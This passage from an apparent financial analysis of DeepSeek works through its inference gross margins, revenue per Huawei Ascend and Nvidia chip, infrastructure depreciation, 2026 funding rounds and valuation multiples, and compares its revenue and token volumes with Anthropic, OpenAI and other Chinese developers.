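Idle equipment could account for part of the money. According to the transcript, most of DeepSeek's chips had arrived only in the previous month or two. If DeepSeek counted depreciation on new, partly idle servers as a direct cost but did not assign it to the API, it would lower the overall margin, as free users do. Free trials of the API could have a similar effect.

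Under accounting rules, a company can also treat the cost of serving free users as a marketing expense, which keeps it out of the gross margin. If DeepSeek had done that with the whole 182 million, it would have reported an overall gross margin of 82.9% and the same net loss.

### The "545%" profit of March 2025

In March 2025, DeepSeek published one-day figures for the cost of running R1 and V3 and the theoretical revenue from them. This was the first time the company had revealed anything about its profit margins on inference, according to Baptista's *China’s DeepSeek claims theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% per day*.

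Readers can rework both sides of the calculation. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia H800 chips each, and assumed that renting a chip costs $2 an hour:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072

For the revenue, 智东西 (2025) gives the token counts and Analytics Vidhya the prices.

| | Tokens (billions) | R1 price per million | Theoretical revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 | $0.14 | $48,000 | 9% |
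| New input | 266 | $0.55 | $146,000 | 26% |
| Output | 168 | $2.19 | $368,000 | 65% |
| Total | 776 | | $562,000 | 100% |

DeepSeek's exact total revenue was $562,027. Subtracting the cost leaves a profit of $474,955, which is a 545% markup on the cost, or a gross margin of 84.5% of revenue.

The number of servers also fits the traffic. According to The Decoder, each server could process 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second. At those speeds, the day's input needed about 95 servers running around the clock and its output about 131, a total very close to the 226.75 that DeepSeek reported. Output therefore used 58% of the servers and would have earned 65% of the revenue.

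The calculation counts only the cost of servers running inference. At night, when demand fell, DeepSeek moved servers to research and training, so their cost was left out during those hours. A company with no research to run at night would have to pay for idle machines, which would lower its margin. The rental price is also an assumption, and at $3 an hour the margin would be 77%.

But the main weakness is the revenue figure, because free use, V3's lower prices and night discounts kept actual revenue far below the theoretical sum. Advisor Perspectives' *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That* (2025) welcomed the openness but stressed that the profits were only potential. ChinaTalk missed this distinction when it wrote that R1's API earned DeepSeek an average of $562,027 a day.

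DeepSeek's actual margin in 2025 may have been deeply negative. If inference cost $87,072 every day, it cost about $32 million over the year, while revenue was about $7 million. DeepSeek would then have spent roughly $4.50 running its models for every dollar of revenue. The estimate is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than four for DeepSeek to have broken even on inference.

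The similarity between the gross margins of 84.5% in 2025 and 82.9% in 2026 is mostly a coincidence. The 2025 figure counts free users as if they had paid, while the 2026 figure, as far as outsiders can tell, excludes them and is based on money that DeepSeek earned.

### The conflicting figures of July 2026

Accounts of The Information's July report on the run rate differ on the margin it gave. Some give over 50%, while PYMNTS gives 70% to 80% on access to "its V4 flagship model". The PYMNTS range is the better one to use for the API because it reflects the updated version of the report and specifies what the margin covers. It is also closer to the 82.9% that The Information obtained in August from people who knew the company's financial data.

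The lower figure could be correct. It is true of any margin between 70% and 80%. It could also describe the whole company in its most recent months, because DeepSeek's overall margin should have risen very quickly as revenue grew.

Suppose costs outside the API were 26 million yuan every month and the API margin was always 82.9%. The next table applies these assumptions to the earlier steady-growth path, in which sales rise 68% a month.

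| Month of 2026 | Revenue (million yuan) | API gross profit (million yuan) | After other direct costs (million yuan) | Overall gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 | 7 | −19 | about −215% |
| April | 42 | 35 | 9 | 20% |
| June | 118 | 97 | 71 | 61% |
| July | 198 | 164 | 138 | 70% |

On these assumptions, DeepSeek needed about 31 million yuan of API sales a month to cover the free app and any other direct costs. It made a gross loss in the first months of the year. By June its overall gross margin was above 50%, and by July it was at the bottom of the range that PYMNTS gives for V4. The 44.6% margin for the seven months averages these very different results, so it is a poor measure of DeepSeek's position by the end of July.

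The real pattern was surely less regular. DeepSeek was buying equipment, the number of free users may have changed, and V4 was cheaper to run than the model it replaced. An API margin that rose during the spring, or margins that differed between models, would also explain why the July and August figures differ a little. If the "flagship" was V4 Pro alone, with a 75% margin on 45% of API revenue, V4 Flash and the older models would need an average margin of about 89% to bring the overall API margin to 82.9%.

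The price rise of 17 August must have widened the margin further. At off-peak prices, the sample workload brought in twice as much revenue on V4 Flash as before, while the cost of running it stayed the same, so an API margin of 82.9% would have risen to about 91%. DeepSeek's price cuts in September reversed part of this gain, although V4.1 Flash also costs less to run.

### Recovering the cost of equipment in ten months

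In the leaked transcript, Liang says DeepSeek buys equipment at the market price and, as a rule of thumb, sets its API prices so that the equipment pays for itself in about ten months. He calls this a reasonable profit and equates it with a "sixfold" return.

The number six probably comes from the accounting life of a server. Liang mentions that DeepSeek writes off servers over three or five years. Five years is 60 months, so a server that earns back its price every ten months brings in six times its price over its life. (Strictly, the profit is five times the price, because the first ten months only recover the outlay.)

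This rule converts directly into a gross margin. If the equipment is the only direct cost, the margin is 1 minus the payback time divided by the server's life:

| Server life | Calculation | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 1 − 10/60 | 83.3% |
| Three years | 1 − 10/36 | 72.2% |

The five-year result is very close to the 82.9% reported in August, and the three-year result falls inside the July range. Electricity, buildings and repairs would lower both a little, unless Liang had already deducted them. The match makes the reported API margin easier to believe, because the transcript was circulating about a month before The Information published the 82.9%. It doesn't prove that DeepSeek uses a five-year life.

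The margin also depends on an accounting choice. With the same servers and customers, it is 83% or 72% depending on how long DeepSeek expects to use the servers. Five years is a long time for AI chips. If newer chips make DeepSeek's servers uneconomic after three years, its true API margin is closer to 72%.

When someone at the meeting objected that a ten-month payback was too profitable, Liang agreed that DeepSeek had room to cut prices. He saw little point, since everyone could already afford the API and lower prices would attract hardly any extra use. He also thought that higher prices would barely reduce use, so doubling the price would almost double revenue. DeepSeek tested this within weeks by raising prices in August. If volume held up as he had predicted, the payback time for a server running V4 Flash fell to about five months. Liang also expected the sixfold return to shrink over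 time to fourfold or threefold, which would mean gross margins of 75% or 67%.

### Revenue per chip in December 2026

On 1 December, DeepSeek published figures for V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, a Chinese AI chip sold on a server card. It released them with the code for DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models, which it had adapted to Huawei's hardware. According to Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, the code is on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the figures cover two hours of live traffic.

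*DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that, at 80% load and off-peak prices, an Ascend card brings in 117.9 yuan an hour and an unnamed competitor's card 318.1 yuan. 赵 takes the competitor's card to be Nvidia's B200 or the related GB200. This is probably right, although DeepSeek has not confirmed it. DeepSeek's code lists only two kinds of supported hardware, the Ascend 950 and the Nvidia generation that includes those two chips. DeepSeek has also published speeds for the attention calculation, one part of the model. The Ascend 950 reaches 31% of the B200's speed when reading input and 36% when writing output, which is close to the 37% ratio between the two cards' hourly revenues.

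The sample workload, which represents thirty coding sessions, costs 8.94 yuan on V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices, so 117.9 yuan pays for about 13 workloads. A single Ascend card could therefore handle roughly 400 sessions an hour if DeepSeek's traffic had the same mix.

Real traffic was similar to the sample workload. Requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, and 97.2% of the input was cached, almost exactly the same share as in the sample. Half of all requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and the model then generated 138 tokens per second, compared with 20 to 22 in early 2025. A provider can usually earn more per chip by serving more people at once and making each wait longer, but DeepSeek did not reach its revenue figure by running a slow service.

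#### What cached input brought in

In *DeepSeek：昇腾每小时118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, the commentator 大G看科技 (2026) attributed 41% of the hourly revenue to cached input and 59% to new input. The calculation multiplies each type's share of the input by its off-peak price, giving 0.972 × 0.02 = 0.019 yuan per million input tokens for cached text and 0.028 × 1 = 0.028 yuan for new text.

But the 41% is a share of input revenue only. Customers also pay 4 yuan per million output tokens, so cached input's share of all revenue must be lower. It is about 22% with one output token for every 100 input tokens, as in the sample workload, and about 37% with one for every 760, the ratio that *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* found for Claude Code. DeepSeek's actual ratio does not appear in these accounts.

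大G看科技 also calculated how caching affects a card's hourly revenue. An Ascend card can process about 26,000 new tokens per second, or 93.7 million an hour, worth 93.7 yuan. If new tokens are only 2.8% of the input, the card handles 35.7 times as much text in the same hour, and the cached tokens add about 65 yuan, for a total of 158.8 yuan. By this account, the price of 0.02 yuan per million cached tokens is not a subsidy, because cached tokens take almost no computation.

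That conclusion is broadly sound, but the calculation treats cached text as free to process. DeepSeek has to store it, load it and search it whenever the model handles a new token. The 158.8 yuan also isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's 117.9, because it is for a card at full load that only processes input. DeepSeek's figure is presumably an average across all the cards in the service, including those that generate output.

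#### How far to trust the 118 yuan

DeepSeek calculated the revenue from its price list, as 财新网's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) shows. As in March 2025, the figure is what the tokens were worth at API prices, not necessarily what DeepSeek collected. If some of the traffic came from free users, actual revenue was lower. Inputs of 98,000 tokens suggest that the traffic came from coding agents rather than people chatting, so the gap between calculated and actual revenue is probably much smaller this time.

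The figure is conservative because it uses off-peak prices. DeepSeek took its measurements from 16:00 to 18:00 on a Tuesday, when customers were paying peak prices. At those prices, the card would have earned 235.8 yuan an hour. If use were spread evenly over the week, which has 35 peak hours, the average would be about 142 yuan an hour.

The assumed 80% load, by contrast, probably makes the estimate too high. 大G看科技 says this load is an assumption, not a measurement, and few services stay that busy through the night and the weekend. If revenue is proportional to load, an average load of 40% would halve the off-peak figure to 59 yuan.

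The comparison with Nvidia depends on load as well. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* puts the Ascend's raw computing power at 17.9% of the Nvidia chip's and its measured performance at 36.9%, and credits DeepSeek's software with the narrower gap in measured performance. The Ascend was 7% behind with eight simultaneous users and 64% behind with 256. The larger gap is the relevant one for DeepSeek, because only a busy service makes much money.

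The sample is small, covering only two hours, one type of server and one model. The figures are also for V4.1 Flash, while the revenue from January to July came partly from V4 Flash. Output from the older model cost half as much, and the model needed more computation for the same job. Adjusting the 117.9 yuan for both differences, using the earlier rough comparison of active parameters, gives about 70 yuan an hour for V4 Flash at its original prices.

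### Setting revenue per chip against its cost

DeepSeek published no costs with its December figures, so its gross margin can't be calculated from them alone. There is no reliable rental price for an Ascend 950DT card, so the best available substitute is the purchase price. In September, 电子技术应用ChinaAET's *单卡最高超25万，华为AI芯片大涨价！* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan per card. They said this was 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, because memory chips had become scarce and expensive.

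A card also needs processors, networking, cooling and a building, so the table shows how long it takes to earn 250,000 yuan and 500,000 yuan, the higher figure including an arbitrary allowance for these other costs. The table uses off-peak prices and excludes electricity costs.

| Average load | Revenue per card-hour (yuan) | Months to earn 250,000 yuan | Months to earn 500,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
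| 80% | 118 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 60% | 88 | 3.9 | 7.7 |
| 40% | 59 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 20% | 29 | 11.6 | 23.2 |

The ten-month payback period Liang gave investors falls well within this range. With equipment at 500,000 yuan per card, it corresponds to an average load of about 46%, which is believable for a service that is quiet at night and keeps some capacity in reserve. At the full 80% load, DeepSeek would recover its money much faster, but Liang was speaking of earlier models, older prices and mostly Nvidia chips.

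By the same test, the reported API margin of 82.9% is plausible on Huawei's chips, though it requires either busy servers or a long write-off period. Equipment worth 500,000 yuan costs 11.4 yuan an hour when written off over five years, which leaves a margin of 90% at 80% load and 81% at 40% load. With a three-year write-off, the margins are 84% and 68%.

The cost of Nvidia's cards depends heavily on where the buyer is. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · 每美元性能* estimates that a B200 costs a cloud company that owns it $1.95 an hour, or about 13 yuan, which is about 4% of the 318 yuan in revenue. But that estimate uses market data from August 2025, and prices have changed since then. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that short-term rental prices for the B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026.

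American export controls cut Chinese buyers off from the normal market, so they face far higher prices. The headline of 钛媒体's *华强北B300整机喊到2400万元前夜，DeepSeek摊开了国产推理算力的经济账* mentions an asking price of 24 million yuan in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market for a complete server with the B300, the B200's successor. If the server holds the usual eight cards, that is 3 million yuan per card. At 318 yuan an hour, a card would take about 13 months to earn its price. An Ascend at the same load would take less time, even with the allowance for other equipment. The B300 should earn somewhat more than the B200, which would shorten the 13 months.

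大G看科技 concluded that the Ascend is worthwhile if it costs less than 37.1% as much as its rival to buy and run, the point at which both cards produce the same margin. Above that point, DeepSeek can still make money on an Ascend as long as the card costs less than the 118 yuan an hour it brings in, and a company that can't buy enough Nvidia cards has good reason to use it.

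## Reading the loss, the infrastructure spending and the valuation

DeepSeek made a net loss of 715 million yuan from January to July 2026, after losing 935 million in all of 2025, according to the financial data The Information obtained. In the same seven months it spent about 11 billion yuan on infrastructure, 23 times its revenue. By the end of October, investors had agreed to a valuation of more than 600 billion yuan. Accounting mostly explains why the loss is so much smaller than the spending. The valuation is harder to explain, because it depends on revenue that DeepSeek does not yet have.

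### A smaller loss for each yuan of revenue

DeepSeek's average monthly loss rose about 31%, from 78 million yuan in 2025 to 102 million in 2026. Average monthly revenue rose 17-fold, so the loss per yuan of revenue fell from almost 20 yuan to about 1.5.

DeepSeek's overall gross margin of 44.6% left it with about 212 million yuan after direct costs. To lose 715 million, it must have had other net costs of 212 + 715 = 927 million yuan, presumably mainly for salaries, research and training new models. This figure is net of any interest or subsidies DeepSeek received, and no report breaks it down.

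凤凰网 gives the infrastructure spending for both years, and the rest of the table follows from the reported revenue and losses.

| | 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (million yuan) | 47.5 | 475 |
| Net loss (million yuan) | 935 | 715 |
| All costs, less other income (million yuan) | 983 | 1,190 |
| The same per month (million yuan) | 82 | 170 |
| Infrastructure spending (million yuan) | 1,200 | 11,000 |
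| Infrastructure spending divided by revenue | 25 | 23 |

DeepSeek spent 25 times its revenue on infrastructure in 2025. The ratio for 2026 is similar because spending and revenue grew at about the same pace.

### How 11 billion yuan can leave so small a loss

DeepSeek's costs for the seven months were 1.19 billion yuan after subtracting other income. Unless that income was very large, DeepSeek could have recorded only about 11% of the infrastructure spending as a cost by the end of July, even if it had paid no salaries.

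The 11 billion covers renting servers and buying chips and other equipment. A company normally counts rent as a cost while it uses the servers. When it buys a server, it exchanges cash for an asset, so it spreads the price over the years it expects to use the machine, as a yearly charge called depreciation. A deposit on chips that have not arrived causes no charge.

Suppose that 10 billion of the 11 billion yuan went on equipment. Written off in equal parts over five years, it costs 10,000 / 60 = 167 million yuan a month. The charge by the end of July then depends on when the equipment started work:

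| Charge for 10 billion yuan of equipment (million yuan) | Five-year write-off | Three-year write-off |
|---|---|---|
| Per month | 167 | 278 |
| By 31 July, if it started work on 1 June | 333 | 556 |
| By 31 July, if it started work on 1 January | 1,167 | 1,944 |
| Over a full year | 2,000 | 3,333 |

If the equipment had been in use since January, its depreciation would have made up almost all of the 1,190 million yuan in costs, even with the slower write-off, leaving 23 million yuan for staff, electricity and everything else. Much of the equipment must therefore have arrived late in the period or still been on order. That fits the recent chip deliveries that Liang mentions in the leaked transcript.

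The loss is small partly because of timing. In the example, DeepSeek had charged only two months of depreciation by July. Charging seven full months would add 834 million yuan and, with nothing else changed, increase the seven-month loss from 715 million to about 1.55 billion yuan.

Higher revenue could cover the charge for the new equipment. At a $1 billion run rate, DeepSeek takes in about 560 million yuan a month. Its costs averaged 170 million a month up to July, and the full charge would raise them to about 290 million. DeepSeek may have been profitable in September, if the run rate was accurate and its other costs had not risen much.

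DeepSeek is unlikely to stay profitable if it carries out its plans. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) describes a gigawatt-scale data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT cards. If each card and its share of other equipment cost 500,000 yuan, as assumed earlier, the project would cost 80 billion yuan. Depreciation over five years would be 16 billion yuan a year, more than twice DeepSeek's revenue at a $1 billion run rate. The annual charge would build up slowly, because Huawei can supply only about 16,000 cards at first.

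### Most of the computing power earns nothing yet

DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its computing power to train new models and less than 30% to run existing ones, according to 张. This split supports Liang's statement to investors that raising revenue was not a priority. A company that wanted as much revenue as possible in 2026 would have used more of its chips to serve customers, especially in August, when it was raising prices and apparently short of capacity.

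The split also lengthens the payback period given by the ten-month rule. If a server that runs models earns back its price in ten months, but only 30% of servers run models, the equipment as a whole takes about 33 months (10 / 0.3) to pay for itself. That is more than half of a five-year life and nearly all of a three-year one. Some of the 30% also serves the free chatbot, so the real payback period is longer. The estimate treats all computing power as equally expensive, although training may well use the better chips.

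Liang told investors that DeepSeek's smaller models run smoothly on gaming graphics chips and can handle most everyday tasks. If DeepSeek served customers on such chips, it could sell more without taking capacity from training. 张 reports only internal tests, so DeepSeek was not yet earning revenue this way.

Training is likely to get more expensive. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters and planned one with 8 trillion, according to a September item from 鉅亨網. The larger model would have five times as many parameters as V4 Pro. Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports an industry analyst's forecast that most leading Chinese models will grow to between 5 and 8 trillion parameters in 2027, and forecasts a rise in spending on computing power, possibly severalfold.

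Estimates of what DeepSeek has paid for training are unreliable. 虎嗅网's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026) puts a single training run for V4 at more than $500 million. DeepSeek's total reported costs from January 2025 to July 2026, less other income, were about 2.2 billion yuan, or $323 million. The estimate can be right only if much of the cost fell outside DeepSeek's accounts, for example because High-Flyer lent it computing power.

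### The June round

Until 2026, Liang paid for all this out of High-Flyer's profits. Accounts of why he changed his mind differ in emphasis. *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* (Li, 2026) points to surging computing costs. China AI Dispatch's *The Convert* cites The Information's reporting that Liang shifted after he saw Anthropic's progress in April and understood how much computing power it implied.

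动察Beating gives more weight to keeping staff as a reason to raise money. Ten of the nearly 300 people listed as authors on the V4 technical report had left DeepSeek by the time it came out, and larger companies were bidding for others. DeepSeek had no outside investors, so there was no market price to show employees what their share options were worth, and a funding round would set one.

DeepSeek's valuation rose from around $10 billion when it opened talks in April to more than $20 billion within days and nearly $45 billion in May, according to *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (Dina, 2026). V4 Flash had been on sale for a few weeks at most, so its revenue can hardly have driven the increase.

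The round closed in June at about 51 billion yuan. Liang put in 20 billion, so outsiders supplied only about 31 billion, including 10 billion from the internet company Tencent and about 5 billion from the battery maker CATL.

According to Wallstreetcn, the investors accepted unusual terms. They put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, so they own their part of DeepSeek indirectly and have no votes in the company. They can't sell for five years. In return, they get privileged financial information and the first chance to invest in later rounds. The only exception was China's national AI fund, which put 1 billion yuan directly into DeepSeek, with voting rights and no lock-up.

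Liang reportedly used the lock-up to deter investors hoping for a quick profit. The investors also have no votes, so they can't force DeepSeek to move chips from research to paying customers, which protects its training budget.

Published valuations for June range from about 338 billion yuan to nearly 400 billion, partly because some include the new investment (post-money) and others don't (pre-money). 动察Beating reports a pre-money valuation of about 350 billion. Adding the 51 billion invested makes about 401 billion, which agrees with the post-money figure of close to 400 billion in 投中网's *DeepSeek投后估值接近4000亿元* (2026). Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) has the firmest source, a stock exchange filing by a luggage maker that had invested indirectly, but it gives only a minimum post-money valuation of 350 billion.

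DeepSeek also set aside new staff options equal to 5% of the company, worth about 17.5 billion yuan at the June price. Companies normally count options as a cost over the years in which employees earn them. If DeepSeek granted all of these options over four years and let employees buy the shares for almost nothing, the charge would be about 4.4 billion yuan a year. That is several times its reported loss, although the charge would not use any cash.

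### The October round and the November registration

Within weeks, DeepSeek was seeking at least 10 billion yuan more. It then raised the target to 50 billion, 80 billion and finally 100 billion. On 22 October, Bloomberg reported that the round had closed at about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion), with a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan. The Information later gave the exact sum as 105.5 billion yuan, or $15.8 billion.

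智东西 reports two reasons for the larger target: the rising price of Nvidia's advanced chips and protection against an AI bubble. If investors might lose interest in AI companies in 2027, DeepSeek had good reason to raise money from them in 2026, even before it could get enough chips to spend it on.

Tencent and CATL's group were again the largest outside investors, with 10 billion yuan each. State investors, including China Mobile and China Telecom, supplied 27% of the money, up from 2% in June.

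DeepSeek has not confirmed the amount, but company records show that the deal went through. On 17 November, the company registered a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan as a new shareholder, according to 钛媒体. 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, reports that the partnership holds 17.265% of DeepSeek for 31 investors, who again have no votes. Liang controls the firm that manages the partnership. 凤凰网 puts his direct and indirect stake in DeepSeek at about 67.42%.

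郑 and most other reports give a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan after the October round. The records allow a rough check. Tencent supplied 9.5653% of the partnership's capital, and if that cost it 10 billion yuan, all 31 investors together paid about 104.5 billion. Dividing by their stake gives the value of the whole company:

104.5 / 0.17265 = 605 billion yuan

That is 10 billion less than the reported figure, but it matches the pre-money valuation of 500 billion plus the 105.5 billion raised. The source of the extra 10 billion is unclear, but the difference is under 2% and hardly matters here. The check depends on press reports of what Tencent paid, because the records don't include the price.

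The two rounds brought in about 156.5 billion yuan. That would pay for more than eight years of infrastructure at the rate DeepSeek spent from January to July 2026, so investors evidently expect it to spend much faster.

### Preparations for a Shanghai listing

By July, DeepSeek had begun talking to accountants and banks about a stock market listing. At that point it planned to finish its financial statements by the end of December, apply in late 2026 or early 2027 and start trading in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*. In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the company had chosen a bank for a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. DeepSeek also appointed the former venture investor Yan Wentao as its first chief financial officer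 that month.

CITIC Securities is preparing DeepSeek's listing and also has a financial interest in the price. 刘 lists CITIC's investment arm among the largest investors in the October round, with 7.65% of the partnership, or about 8 billion yuan by the same calculation as for Tencent.

No IPO application appears in 鉅亨網's headlines up to 2 December, and the latest reported timetable still had DeepSeek filing at the end of the year. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a somewhat faster schedule from The Wall Street Journal, with a possible listing early in 2027.

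A listing would give outsiders the first audited accounts of DeepSeek, showing how much equipment it owns, how fast it writes the equipment off and how much it has paid for chips that have not arrived. According to 动察Beating, if DeepSeek applies to list by the end of 2026, investors who joined in October can sell in 2029 at the earliest, and those who joined in June have to wait until 2031.

### What investors paid for each yuan of revenue

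Investors often compare a company's valuation with a year's revenue. For DeepSeek, the ratio depends mainly on which revenue figure they choose. The table uses The Information's August exchange rate of about 6.72 yuan to the dollar.

| Yearly revenue | Billion yuan | Multiple at 500 billion yuan (pre-money) | Multiple at 615.5 billion yuan (post-money) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July 2026, annualized | 0.81 | 614 | 756 |
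| July run rate, $400 million | 2.69 | 186 | 229 |
| July run rate, $500 million | 3.36 | 149 | 183 |
| September run rate, $1 billion | 6.72 | 74 | 92 |

PYMNTS gave a multiple of 148 in July, which matches the third row apart from rounding. It used the top of the reported revenue range, which gives the lowest multiple.

The pre-money column better shows how investors valued the business itself, because the post-money valuation includes the cash they had just paid in. Even using the $1 billion run rate, the most favourable revenue figure, the pre-money valuation is 74 times revenue.

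DeepSeek would have to grow a lot to justify a multiple of 74. If it has matured by 2031 and investors then value it at ten times its revenue, a generous but plausible multiple for a profitable technology company, it would need revenue of about 62 billion yuan ($9.2 billion) to be worth October's 615.5 billion yuan. Starting from a run rate of $1 billion, revenue would have to grow by about 56% a year for five years just for October's investors to get their money back. For them to double their money, it would have to grow by about 79% a year. If DeepSeek sold more shares in the meantime, each investor's stake would shrink and the required growth would be higher.

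### The case for the price

Investors can point out that DeepSeek has already grown much faster than that, and that its high API gross margin would leave most of any extra revenue for research. If training takes over 70% of the computing power, current revenue comes from less than 30% of it, so DeepSeek could also sell more by moving some from training to serving customers, provided there was demand.

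DeepSeek could also recover some of its infrastructure spending. Huawei and Nvidia chips both rose in price during 2026, so the company could probably resell recent purchases without a large loss. Resale prices would probably fall quickly if a better chip appeared or the shortage ended.

STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026) reports that most of the industrial investors cared more about working with DeepSeek than about its revenue, and that a large share of the investors also wanted to support Chinese AI models. A phone maker or a telecoms company may gain enough from early access to DeepSeek's technology to justify a poor return on the shares. The price they paid is therefore weaker evidence of what DeepSeek will earn.

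Liang's own 20 billion yuan is stronger evidence, since he knows the accounts. But he also had another reason to invest, because the money helped him keep control of the company.

### The case against it

China AI Dispatch called DeepSeek's revenue "real but small", and 虎嗅网 noted in June that the API, the company's only source of income, had to compete with DeepSeek's own open weights. The August price rise could account for all of the growth since July.

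The terms should also have lowered the price, because an investor who can't vote, sell or negotiate would normally ask for a discount. According to STAR Market Daily, some October investors asked for better terms and were told there was no room for discussion, and participants got little information about the company. One group of prospective investors decided to wait after factoring taxes and other costs into its estimated return.

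In November, shares in Anthropic fell below their listing price within a week of the company's debut, 鉅亨網 reported. The fall was another warning sign from public markets, but DeepSeek's investors can't react to such news for years.

The sceptics have the stronger argument on whether DeepSeek's 2026 revenue supports its 500 billion yuan valuation. Even at a $1 billion annual run rate and with no costs, the company would take 74 years to earn that much. Investors were paying mostly for models that DeepSeek had yet to train. They could take V4 Flash as evidence that developers will pay for a good, cheap model, but not as a guide to how much the next one will earn.

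## Comparing DeepSeek with its rivals and testing whether the revenue can last

DeepSeek handles more tokens on OpenRouter than any other developer, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic took in as much money every nine hours as DeepSeek had in seven months. Low prices account for much of the gap. They also make DeepSeek's revenue hard to defend, because many customers came for the price and can leave for a lower one. Other companies that run DeepSeek's models, and rivals with cheap models of their own, threaten its sales more than American policy does, since few American businesses pay DeepSeek directly.

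### Revenue and margins

Anthropic's revenue is the best documented because the company had to file accounts with the American securities regulator before its shares began trading in November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports unaudited revenue of $16,956 million for July to September, citing that filing.

The other figures come from press reports or company announcements. 凤凰网 collected The Information's figures for OpenAI's revenue and both American companies' gross margins, along with run rates from Bloomberg and CNBC. 张 gives the run rates that Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, announced.

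| Company | Revenue | Run rate | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion, July–September 2026 | Over $65 billion, August 2026 | 40% in 2025; forecast of 63% for 2026 |
| OpenAI | $5.7 billion, January–March 2026 | $40 billion, August 2026 | 39%, January–March 2026 |
| Zhipu | – | $1.8 billion, reported September 2026 | – |
| MiniMax | – | $0.8 billion, August 2026 | – |
| DeepSeek | $70.7 million, January–July 2026 | $1 billion, September 2026 | 44.6% overall, 82.9% on the API, January–July 2026 |

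Anthropic's run rate is consistent with its accounts. Four times its third-quarter revenue is $67.8 billion, close to the run rate Bloomberg reported in August. Four times OpenAI's first-quarter revenue is only $22.8 billion, so if CNBC's figure is right, OpenAI's sales must have grown by about 75% between that quarter and August.

DeepSeek's growth looks less unusual beside that of Anthropic and MiniMax. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue grew 12-fold in a year, from $1.4 billion. MiniMax's run rate rose more than fivefold between February and August. DeepSeek's average monthly revenue grew faster than either, about 17-fold, but from less than $600,000.

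Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had a revenue run rate almost twice as high as DeepSeek's, although Zhipu's models handle far fewer tokens on OpenRouter.

DeepSeek does better on gross margin, and 张 points out that its API margin was higher than the margins of Anthropic and OpenAI. But that compares DeepSeek's paid service with the other two companies' entire businesses. According to 钛媒体, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week by December, and just over 100 million paid. If OpenAI's 39% margin includes the cost of serving free users, DeepSeek's overall margin of 44.6% is the fairer comparison. It is slightly higher than OpenAI's and well below the 63% forecast for Anthropic.

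### Why so many tokens bring in so little money

From 23 to 29 November, the October version of V4.1 Flash handled 100 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens on OpenRouter. 刘 reports that this was a record for the platform and more than the other nine models in the top ten combined.

Those 100 trillion tokens were worth about $1.3 million at DeepSeek's off-peak prices with the sample workload's mix, or about $3.8 million with a cached share of 80%. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to $1.3 billion a week, about a thousand times the lower figure.

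OpenRouter also publishes each model's share of its users' spending. *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周* (刘, 2026) lists software as the largest category, with 40.2% of all spending, and writing and changing code as 16.2% of the total. The next table compares each model's share of that spending with its tokens on all tasks.

| Model | Tokens in the week of 16–22 November (trillion) | Share of spending on writing code | Percentage points per trillion tokens |
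|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 65 | 5.2% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.0 | 22% | 3.2 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.5 (previous week) | 10.1% | 2.9 |

Users apparently spent about 40 times as much per token on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as on DeepSeek's model. The estimate is rough because it assumes that coding makes up the same share of all three models' use, so a model that people use mainly for code would look more expensive than it is.

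The figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro is more surprising, because its developer, Moonshot, is also Chinese and earned about 36 times as much per token as DeepSeek by the same measure. Chinese companies therefore don't have to charge low prices. K3.1 Pro was also the highest-ranked Chinese model on Artificial Analysis's index at the end of November, in 11th place and 18 points behind the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. Developers seem willing to pay much more for a model that fails less often on hard tasks.

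OpenRouter shows only part of the market, leaving out cloud platforms, private installations, consumer apps and what developers buy directly from a model's maker. DeepSeek's own agent software alone used about 92 trillion tokens a day in November, or 644 trillion a week, more than two and a half times the traffic of all models on OpenRouter. The weekly totals are also inexact. For the week to 15 November, 刘 gives 194 trillion, but DoNews' *周Token消耗榜&#124;“面包块”揭晓真身，小米MiMo重返前十* gives 211 trillion.

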